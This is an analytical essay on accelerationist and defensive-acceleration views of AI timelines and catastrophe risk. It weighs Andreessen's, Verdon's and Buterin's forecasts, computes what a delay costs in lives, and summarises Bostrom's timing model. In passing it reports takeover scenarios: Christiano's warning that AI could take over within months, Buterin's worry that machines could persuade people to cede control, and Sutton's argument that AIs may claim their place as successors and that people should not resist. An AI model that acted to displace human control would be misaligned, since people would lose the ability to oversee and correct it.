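# Accelerationist and defensive-acceleration arguments that advanced AI can come soon with little risk of catastrophe

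## Who the accelerationists are and what they wrote

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want people to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. In 2023, Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, made a similar case for rapid progress under the name techno-optimism. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, responded that year with d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which calls for speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power.

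These writers all think technology has already done people a great deal of good, and they dislike handing control of it to a small central body. The view that advanced AI can come soon and will probably turn out fine doesn't describe all of them well. Buterin thinks AI could kill everyone, and the founders of e/acc look forward to minds that are not human at all.

### Terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. A system could be transformative without being superintelligent, for instance by doing ordinary office work at a tiny fraction of the present cost.

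Catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, unless an author clearly means something else. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if the survivors could rebuild and still run their own affairs. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

The arrival date of advanced AI is often confused with its takeoff speed. The arrival date, or timeline, is the calendar year in which AI reaches some stated level. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, whenever that begins. If AI matches human experts in 2028 and takes another twenty years to far surpass them, it arrives early but takes off slowly, and people have two decades of living with such systems in which to find and fix faults. If AI reaches the same level only in 2050 but far surpasses experts within six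 months, people have longer to prepare but almost no time to react. An argument that depends on society adjusting as it goes could therefore hold for the early arrival and fail for the late one.

Wanting AI to come soon is also different from expecting it to, since a person can campaign for AI to come as fast as possible while expecting it to take fifty years.

### From Nick Land to e/acc

The word accelerationism is older than e/acc and has its roots in French philosophy of the 1970s, when Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari speculated that radicals might do better to push the disruptive forces of capitalism further than to resist them. In the 1990s the English philosopher Nick Land, then at the University of Warwick, developed a much darker version with a collective called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. Land treated capitalism as a force with its own direction, towards a technological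 singularity in which AI surpasses humanity and eliminates it. In 1994 he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future," the line that opens The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

The critic Benjamin Noys named the tendency around 2010, intending the term as a criticism. Left-wing writers such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams then tried to claim the name for a politics that would use capitalist technology to move beyond capitalism. (Far-right extremists also use the word, but they mean hastening social collapse through violence, which is distinct from e/acc.) In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land predicted that events would outrun people's ability to think about them coherently, and he offered no reassurance. Later accelerationists kept much of his picture of an economy that drives itself but expected a better outcome, for which Land's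 work gives no reasons.

In May 2022 four pseudonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle, published a newsletter containing the earliest known reference to effective accelerationism. Jezos announced the movement on Twitter the same month. His announcement was more an invitation ("We hope you join us in this new endeavour") than a plan, and he has since admitted that it was a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often rank AI among the gravest dangers to humanity.

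On July 10, 2022, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out their thinking in point form in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up, and that this tendency produced life, intelligence and capitalism. They conclude that nobody should try to steer technology from the top. They want markets to discover what each new technology is good for, and engineers to work on moving intelligence into non-biological forms that can spread to the stars. They also like the idea of many small states with different systems of government competing for members and capital.

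*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* states that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". This matters to anyone who reads e/acc for reassurance about human survival, because a future in which machines carried on without us might still count as a success by e/acc's standard.

The founders do not oppose all safety work. Bayeslord complained about people who claimed they did and called reliability engineering "valuable work", but he also said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". The New Atlantis found that the movement was surer of what it opposed than of what it supported. In an informal Twitter poll, the movement's followers split about evenly between left and right.

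### Andreessen's two essays

E/acc might have stayed a Twitter subculture if the argument over AI had not become public in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". Accelerationists found it bizarre that technologists would warn about their own products, and well-known investors and founders began adding the e/acc label to their profiles, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

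Andreessen's first long contribution was "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023 on the site of his venture capital firm, a16z. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. The essay addresses five fears: that AI will kill us, ruin society through harmful content, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepts only the last. To counter it, he wants police and courts to apply existing criminal law, and he wants major efforts to use AI for defence against hackers, terrorists and disease. He then adds the danger he considers greatest, that China will win global dominance in AI. In response, he wants the United States and its allies to build AI and push it into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly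 can". In a podcast the firm released the same month, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) discussed the idea that the free market should decide the technology's future.

The a16z essay can mislead a newcomer in two ways. Andreessen uses "AI alignment" for attempts to stop AI from producing speech that somebody considers harmful, so most of his criticism of alignment does not apply to alignment in the sense given above. He also spends many paragraphs on motives, which do not settle whether the danger is real. He borrows a distinction from the history of Prohibition to sort those who want regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from it. Large firms do sometimes welcome rules that small rivals cannot afford, but Andreessen has a financial interest too. His firm invests in AI companies,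 as he acknowledges at the end, and it would lose money under some of the restrictions he attacks.

Andreessen (2023) widened his case on October 16, 2023, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, written mostly in short declarations beginning "We believe". He argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that free markets are the best way to organise it, so people should deliberately speed it up. He wants cheap energy and intelligence to reinforce each other until most goods cost almost nothing. He lists several ideas as enemies, including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the Precautionary Principle, the rule that an innovator should hold back until there is good evidence of safety. He argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that the technology would have prevented.

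Andreessen openly borrows from the earlier writers. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, and his closing list of "patron saints" includes Land, Jezos and bayeslord. But he disagrees with them about the place of human beings. Land thought the machine would eventually not need people, and the e/acc notes express at best indifference about whether minds stay human. Andreessen calls the machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and insists that it works for us. Because of this disagreement, one writer's reasons may not support another's conclusion.

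### Buterin's reply

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) on November 27, the same month OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Fortune (2023) presented the 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. It also responds to e/acc, which Buterin discusses by name.

He concedes that gains in food, sanitation and medicine over the past century have affected life expectancy more than even the world wars did, and that delaying such gains by a decade is extremely harmful. He also agrees with e/acc that regulators have been too slow to approve vaccines and drugs. But he argues that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate work by engineers, firms and states. In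 his view, an "inexorable 'techno-capital machine'" did not produce these results, and the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right technologies.

Buterin calls his position d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The last comes from "differential technology development", an earlier proposal by effective altruists to bring protective technologies forward and hold dangerous ones back. Buterin wants money and talent to go into local supplies that keep working when international trade breaks down, clean indoor air, fast vaccines, secure computers, and tools that help people judge what is true. He also includes blockchains and cryptography, his own field. He hopes that if attackers can do less damage, governments will have less reason to watch and coerce everyone in order to stop them.

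Buterin treats AI separately from other inventions because he regards it as a new kind of mind that may overtake ours. He admits that his list of defences does not yet deal with superintelligence. For that he favours tools that keep people involved in thinking and deciding, starting with software that a person and an AI use together and leading, much later, to brain-computer interfaces and perhaps uploaded minds. He also asks whether agreements to ban research on extremely advanced AI might be more popular than licensing a few firms to do it. In nine small online polls he ran, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting any single company, government or international body monopolise it. The respondents were followers of a blockchain entrepreneur, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion, but they do show that his own circle was far from wanting speed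 regardless of the consequences.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin tells e/acc supporters that d/acc is "a subspecies of e/acc", but one that is "much more selective and intentional". The two do overlap, since both encourage engineers to build. Buterin thinks the safety movement has erred by telling AI developers little except to stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes, and he wants a message that leaves them profitable work to do. But the remark comes from a list in which he welcomes several other camps in the same way. He tells solarpunks, who imagine a green high-tech future, that d/acc is a subspecies of solarpunk, and he tells effective altruists that it is a re-branding of one of their ideas. The remark is therefore better read as an invitation than as a classification. An e/acc supporter who accepted the invitation in earnest would have to give up the belief that the process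 finds a good direction by itself, which is close to the centre of the July 2022 notes.

### Politics from 2023 onward

On December 1, 2023, a few days after Buterin's essay, Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* identified the pseudonymous Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had founded an AI hardware start-up, Extropic, in 2022. A forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and confirmed that the voices matched. Verdon, like Andreessen, had a business that would gain from rapid AI development. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says e/acc reached the mainstream during the OpenAI crisis of those same weeks, and it describes both e/acc and effective altruism as "a thin philosophical veneer" over what the industry wanted anyway.

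The US government was at first unsympathetic to accelerationism. In 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a defence conference that breaking things was unacceptable in AI. The industry grew more optimistic after Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 2024. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, welcomed the prospect of less red tape; Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name; and venture capitalists looked forward to easier mergers. These reactions are good evidence that accelerationists had hopes for the new administration, but weaker evidence that they shaped its policy. Investors have ordinary commercial reasons to want fewer rules, and a president can dislike regulation without being influenced by Jezos's writing.

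Those hopes were disappointed, judging by *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, which the technology news site 404 Media published after Trump had returned to office. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is the accelerationists' insult for people who want to slow technology down, and 404 Media applied it to Trump. The site blamed the accelerationists, who it said had repeatedly damaged their own cause.

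### Three premises

The case that powerful AI need not end in catastrophe rests on three premises, which authors combine in different ways. The selection premise is that evolution, thermodynamics or markets favour good kinds of AI without central direction. The balance premise is that many competing AI systems will stop any one of them from dominating. The defence premise is that technology can make protection easier than attack, even against very capable AI.

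## Establish what each author predicts about date and danger

Each of these premises would support the forecast that powerful AI can arrive soon and will probably not end in catastrophe. Verdon, Andreessen and Buterin have mostly not made that forecast, at least not in a form anyone could check.

Readers can check a prediction about when AI will arrive only if it specifies a level of AI as well as a year, because someone can think that chatbots already match human experts and that superintelligence is forty years off. A prediction about danger needs a stated outcome and, ideally, a probability. People who argue about AI call this probability p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but many who quote one don't say whether they are assuming that superintelligence arrives. Suppose someone puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone this century at 9%. If she is sure it will arrive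 this century, she thinks it is 9% likely to be lethal. If she thinks it has only a 50% chance of arriving, she must think it is 18% likely to be lethal once it is here. The same figure can therefore come from someone fairly relaxed about the technology or from someone who fears it and doubts it will come.

### Verdon

Verdon co-founded an accelerationist movement, but it is hard to attribute any forecast to him. The notes he and bayeslord published in July 2022 give no year for any level of AI and no probability of catastrophe. Their physical argument could not supply a year either, because they attribute both life and capitalism to the same tendency, and the two began billions of years apart. The argument is therefore consistent with superintelligence arriving in 2030 or a thousand years later.

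Neither his campaigning nor his start-up, Extropic, shows that he expects AI soon. A hardware start-up needs customers who want more computing, and it would have them even if AI never did more than office work. People in e/acc complain that regulators and worried technologists can hold AI back for a long time. Someone certain that superintelligence would come within five years, whatever anyone did, would have less reason to start a movement.

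Verdon's hostility to AI safety campaigners doesn't show that he has a low p(doom), though he may well have one. The notes put no special value on biological minds, so Verdon might not call a future doom even if Buterin would. The same low p(doom) would therefore mean something different for Verdon than for Buterin.

### Andreessen

In 2023 Andreessen made claims about the danger of AI but gave no dates. Fortune (2023) quoted him describing AI as a "technical development", perhaps the most powerful ever, and insisting that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". That remark applies to the risk that an AI system turns on people for reasons of its own, but not to the risk that people use AI to do harm, which he acknowledged was real in his essay from the same month.

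The best guess is that Andreessen's estimate is close to zero, which would fit his tone, but he has explained why his public remarks are an imperfect guide to his opinions. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded a few weeks after the essay came out, he said that people who run or invest in companies have to answer for what they say. He added that his firm is regulated and that he waits for moments when his views are "palatable for the people who rely on me". He was speaking generally, and nothing in the remark suggests that he privately fears AI. But because he chooses when to share his views, his not giving an estimate is only weak evidence that it is low.

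On April 6, 2026, Marc Andreessen posted "AGI is already here" on X, according to Analytics Drift's *Marc Andreessen Says AGI Is Already Here*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person can. He repeated the claim on Joe Rogan's podcast, in an episode his firm posted on May 20, and said AGI had arrived about three months earlier, or around February. TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* lists GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 as the models he had in mind. His reason was that 99% of the time, AI gives him a better answer than almost any expert he can reach would.

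This claim is less dramatic than it sounds, because he is measuring the quality of answers as judged by the person who asked the questions. A system could pass that test without being able to run a laboratory or a company by itself. ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* notes that he cited no scientific definition of AGI and no industry consensus. Analytics Drift recalled that in April 2013 he was just as sure about Google Glass, a small computer worn as spectacles, which was off the market by 2015. One misjudgment about a gadget is weak evidence about AI, but both times he was praising a technology that his firm had invested in.

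His other remarks from the same months suggest that he expects a slow transformation. Three days before the post on X, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarised his view that AI utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", since eight billion people live in a messy world. Andreessen returned to the subject in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation posted on June 29, where he argued that the largest economic effects are still ahead and that many of the biggest obstacles are regulation, policy and infrastructure.

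These statements fit together if AI is already clever enough but the rest of the world is slow to use it. On that reading, AGI in his sense arrived in early 2026, and transformative AI is still on its way. He may have a year in mind for transformative AI or superintelligence, but his firm's summaries of these conversations don't include one. Although a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* has "AI Timelines" in its title, its summary covers prices, competition and a market that still feels early.

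Andreessen was as optimistic about AI's dangers in 2026 as he had been in 2023. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he discussed public fears of automation and surveillance but expected the long-term impact to be "overwhelmingly positive", in his firm's words. In June, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he attributed many common fears of technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity.

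CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*, which summarises a conversation hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives no probability of catastrophe. The organisers assume that AI will transform the world and ask who will bear the losses and how to keep them "survivable". They seem to mean economic and social losses. Andreessen now advises the US president on science and technology, so it would be useful to know whether he puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred or one in a million. A person could hold either figure and still call the likely impact overwhelmingly positive.

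### Buterin

In a 2024 interview, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reminded Buterin that in 2023 he had put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, "like extinction", at around 10%. Buterin said his estimate had come down slightly, to maybe 9% or 8%.

His main reason was that progress had felt slower than people expected. The leap from March 2022 to March 2023 struck him as bigger than the one over the following year, which made scenarios where everything goes wrong within five years look less likely. He attributed the slowdown partly to developers having discovered that they could spend a billion dollars on training a model instead of a hundred, a jump they could make only once. He also suggested, though he wasn't convinced, that engineers had begun to take the risks seriously and were holding back. He was glad that worries about AI had reached the general public, even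 if the subject had become badly polarised.

Whether a risk of 8% or 9% counts as low depends on what a person would do about it. Wiblin, whose own estimate was similar, called it almost the most inconvenient number to have. He argued that if the risk were one in a thousand, the benefits of AI would far outweigh the danger and people should press ahead. If it were one in two, he thought carrying on as now would be crazy. Around one in ten, he found it unclear whether the benefits justify the risk. Buterin agreed and compared the problem to Covid, which he thought was so hard politically because it was too serious to ignore but not deadly enough to unite everyone. By engineering standards, 9% is very high. Nobody would board an aircraft with a one in eleven chance of crashing, and Buterin was estimating the chance of an outcome on the scale of extinction.

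In the same interview, he said he thought that in 2022 or 2023 AI had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He expected future historians to date the start of a "roughly-human-level-AI era" to about then. By that loose standard, he dated human-level AI about three years earlier than Andreessen did. The two men can therefore agree that something like human-level AI is already here but disagree about whether it is dangerous.

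Buterin (2025) wrote in *d/acc* in January that superintelligence might arrive in five years or in fifty, and that in either case a good outcome was not clearly the default. Two other passages in the essay could be mistaken for predictions. It opens with a story set in 2042, in which people with air testers and personal AI assistants aren't much troubled by a new pandemic. He wrote the story to illustrate defensive technology, not to predict that the world will still look so ordinary in 2042. Later he asks what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might be five years away. He wants his plans to work even in this case, which he calls the "least convenient world", but he doesn't say how likely he thinks it is.

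His proposals for that scenario included a way to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90% to 99% for a year or two, which suggests that he did not think the danger was negligible.

Buterin came closer to giving a date in July 2025, in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He was replying to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one ending, kills everybody by 2030. Buterin said that his own timelines were longer than 2027, but that he was not trying to settle the question. He also noted that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own had been doubling roughly every seven months, and that if this continued, they would be able to work alone for the equivalent of a whole career by the mid-2030s.

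Going from a task of one hour to a career of 80,000 hours takes a little over sixteen doublings. At seven months each, that is about nine and a half years, which from 2025 leads to late 2034 or so. If the doubling time were half as long, the date would be early 2030. Buterin presented the mid-2030s as what follows if the trend holds, not as his own prediction, though he did call it "still a very fast timeline".

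In that essay, Buterin mostly argues against the idea that a superintelligent AI could easily wipe people out, but he still thinks it is good to slow superintelligence down, because more time to prepare makes its arrival less risky. A month later, in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025), he expected the greatest risks to come from militaries and other powerful bodies that can exempt themselves from safety rules.

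In July 2026, the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (2026) reported that Buterin had contrasted two positions on AI with very different assumptions about how fast and how far it will progress. By December he was arguing with Scott Alexander over "Plan C", in which a company that people trust to be safe would seek a decisive lead in AI. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he thinks such a closed race could centralise decisions about advanced AI and deepen mistrust between the competitors. A few days later, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported that he would prefer wider access to models, distributed defences and international oversight.

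Buterin's figure of "8% or 9%" dates from 2024, and he arrived at it partly because AI seemed to be slowing down, so it may not be his current view.

### The dates beside the pace of 2026

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people reconsidering their timelines in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that AI research was speeding up. Mowshowitz also found plenty of sceptics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. His view shows that a short timeline is little evidence of optimism.

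Faster progress weakens the main reason Buterin gave for lowering his estimate. He may not have raised it again, though, because his other reason, that more people now take the danger seriously, may have grown stronger. Superhuman AI could still come later than 2027, as he said it would.

The same news makes Andreessen's claim about capability seem less exaggerated, but it is little evidence for or against his claim that society changes slowly, because AI could speed up research in a few laboratories well before hospitals, schools and courts change how they work.

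People can check a forecast of when AI will arrive once the year comes, provided that it names a level of AI. They can't yet check estimates of p(doom) this way, because anyone who thought the danger would begin with superintelligence would have expected the world to still be here in 2026, whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

The table lists what each man had stated by each date. "None" means he gave no figure in the statements described here, though he may have one he hasn't shared.

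| Author | Arrival date | Risk estimate | Date of statement | Does "soon and low risk" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon | None | None | July 2022 | Unknown on both counts |
| Andreessen | None | No number; AI "doesn't want to kill you" | June 2023 | Low risk, probably; soon, unknown |
| Andreessen | AGI in about February 2026; largest economic effects still ahead | No number; long-term impact "overwhelmingly positive" | April to June 2026 | The closest fit, though he expects society to change slowly |
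| Buterin | Roughly human-level AI from 2022 or 2023 | 8% or 9% for a terrible outcome such as extinction | 2024 | No, the risk is too high |
| Buterin | Superintelligence in five years or fifty | No number; a good outcome is not clearly the default | January 2025 | No on both counts |
| Buterin | Superhuman AI later than 2027 | No number; slowing superintelligence would lower the risk | July 2025 | No, he wants more time |

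## Separate a low probability from a different view of the outcome or of delay

People can be calm about AI for three different reasons, so we couldn't infer how worried each of these men is even from a precise p(doom). They may think catastrophe is improbable. They may expect what others call catastrophe and not mind it. Or they may accept that the danger is real but think that waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented. Only the first reason is a forecast; the other two depend largely on what a person values, so a reader can reject them without disputing any prediction about AI.

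Andreessen is calm partly because he doubts that AI will turn on people and partly because he thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. The founders of e/acc rely more on their view of the outcome. Buterin agrees that delay is harmful, but he thinks the risk is high and dislikes the outcome that e/acc would accept.

### Machines as successors

The e/acc founders disclaimed any allegiance to "the biological substrate", meaning that a mind made of silicon could matter as much as one made of brain cells. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that most of the universe's usable energy lies outside the solar system and that intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach it. It compares attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe. It adds that if every ancestral species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots, we would never have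 existed.

That is true, but it gives the older species no reason to welcome the newer one. Humans can be glad they evolved, but the animals they displaced gained nothing from it.

The founders also rely on the factual claim that conscious minds will outcompete "zombies", the notes' term for machines that are extremely intelligent but feel nothing. They argue for this on evolutionary and thermodynamic grounds. If they are wrong, machines could spread to the stars with no conscious being there to enjoy it, and even a person with no attachment to biology might consider that a disaster.

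Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Patel introduced him as one of the founding fathers of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and wanted people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In an earlier talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He suggested that they might eventually assert their place as our successors, and that people should not resist.

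Sutton is therefore concerned with how people treat new minds, while the e/acc founders mostly care how much intelligence there is and how far it spreads. According to the National University of Singapore's NUS News, he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades and thinks the result will be an "unalloyed good".

Calling succession inevitable doesn't show that it is good, since death from old age has been inevitable too. How the succession happens also matters. People might hand over control gradually and live out comfortable lives, or machines might kill them. Both are catastrophes in the sense used here, because humans permanently lose control, but someone could welcome the first and be horrified by the second. A person who was certain of a peaceful handover could therefore have a p(doom) of 100% and still welcome the outcome.

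Buterin would object even to the peaceful version. For *My techno-optimism*, he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, and the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels. Humans there are healthy and comfortable, and most choose to live for about 400 years, but AI systems called Minds make all the important decisions. Buterin thinks this makes the humans pets. He doubts that people could stay in charge by giving orders, as they do in Star Trek, because societies that let the machines decide would outcompete those that didn't. He also thinks the machines might persuade people to give up control. He compares this to being legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects that most adults could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

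Buterin values human agency because he thinks humans are the only things we know of that sometimes try to work out what is good and then act on it. He still holds this view. In March, he said in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) that he understood why people feel uneasy about AI that automates everything as fast as possible. He returned to the subject in May in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a conversation that Andreessen's firm posted.

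Buterin is willing to consider uploading human minds to computers, but unlike e/acc, he wants the minds that run the future to be ours, or to grow out of ours by our own choice. His 8% or 9% estimate was for a terrible outcome "like extinction", which may not include a future in which AIs keep humans as well-treated pets. In 2023 he described that future as very hard to escape, so he may think an outcome he would reject is much more likely than 9%.

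### The cost of waiting

Andreessen blames anyone who slows AI for the deaths that AI could have prevented. Fortune (2023) reported that his 2023 manifesto calls such deaths "a form of murder". In a passage quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he says medicine today is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He still seems to stand by the argument, because in January 2026 his firm reposted a conversation about the manifesto between Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

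"Murder" is the wrong word for a failure to save someone, particularly by people trying to prevent other deaths. A second Fortune article (2023) raised two better questions: whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. Both objections still apply in 2026. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, almost everyone who signed a recent letter about slowing the most advanced AI wants better doctors and better science, but not superintelligence. If ordinary AI can find most of the cures, delaying only superintelligence would lead to far fewer deaths than Andreessen suggests.

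Buterin argues this more mildly. He complains that medical regulators treat 20 deaths in an experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic, and he is very uneasy about slowing technology in general. But he treats the harm from delay as one consideration among several. He wrote in January 2025 that "we also have to slow down the bad", in a passage quoted by Bitcoinist.

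### A break-even sum

We can estimate how much a one-year delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that only people now alive count, that every death counts equally, and that AI would prevent all deaths once it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.73 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a fifth of deaths, the break-even reduction falls to about 0.15 percentage points.

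Whether a year's delay could reduce the risk enough to justify itself depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If the risk starts at 9%, the year has to bring it down to about 8.3%, which sounds achievable. If it starts at 1%, the year has to remove nearly three-quarters of it, and if it starts at 0.5%, even removing all of it wouldn't make up for the delay. Andreessen therefore can't show that "any" slowing causes more deaths than it prevents without saying how large he thinks the risk is and how quickly safety work would reduce it.

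Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise come in 2030, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 7.3 percentage points to offset the deaths AI would have prevented in those ten years, assuming it would prevent every death, or by 1.5 points if it would prevent a fifth. Starting from Buterin's 9%, a 7.3-point reduction would bring the risk below 2%.

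Counting years of life instead of deaths can change the break-even point for one year's delay a lot. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If AI gave each person it saved another ten years, while everyone lost 40 to extinction, the break-even point would drop from 0.73 points to about 0.18. If AI stopped people ageing altogether, those who died during the delay would lose centuries, but so would everyone killed in a catastrophe, and the break-even point would return to about 0.73.

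Counting future people usually makes the case for waiting much stronger, because extinction would prevent them from living, while a year's delay need not. If extinction would prevent the births of a hundred times as many people as are alive now, and each counts as much as we do, the break-even point falls to about 0.007 points. This assumes that the delay doesn't make some other disaster more likely, and that the machines left after a catastrophe would not have lives worth counting. An e/acc supporter could deny the second assumption. Someone who thinks machine descendants are as good as human ones can care a great deal about the distant future and still see little reason to wait.

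One case falls awkwardly in between. A long pause gives people time to have children, and if catastrophe comes anyway, those children die too. *Guys I might be an e/acc* is a post with a similar rough calculation, and in the discussion of it, its author asked how many such young people it would be acceptable to create in exchange for more years for those alive now.

### Bostrom's timing paper

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* was an early and influential warning about AI, has worked out the harm of delay in more detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more familiar comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to play are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. His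 analysis takes a "person-affecting" view, counting only the interests of people who already exist, though he doesn't claim that this is the whole of ethics.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. He assumes that if it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give people an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people an average of only 60 more years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

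Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to launch is when another year's improvement in safety no longer outweighs the deaths during that year. The table gives some of his results.

| Risk reduction per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
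| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The waits are short when research is very fast, because it soon makes AI safe. They are often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. The waits are longest when research moves at an intermediate speed and the initial risk is high.

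These results favour haste too much because Bostrom gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which makes the average remaining life 40 years. At that rate, about 205 million people would die in the first year of waiting, more than three times the 62 million implied by his figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people who die are old, so fewer of the people now alive will die in the next few years than his model assumes, and more will die later. If his formula uses the actual death rate of about 0.73% a year, an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting between eleven and twelve years instead of eight months. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but eight months is much too short.

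In later versions, Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future, or valuing each extra year less as life gets longer, generally favours waiting, while expecting life after superintelligence to be much better favours launching sooner. With moderate values for all three, and an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, he calculates that the best wait is 8.4 years, when launching would have about a 21% chance of killing everyone. Giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor would generally favour an earlier launch, because they have less to lose.

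He also separates the time before developers have a system capable of superintelligence from the time between then and its wide release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the real system to study, so he often finds it best to get there quickly and then pause for a few months or years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause could backfire, for instance by pushing the work into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His advice differs from Andreessen's "as fast and hard as we possibly can" because it requires developers to be willing to stop at the most profitable moment.

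### Replies to Bostrom

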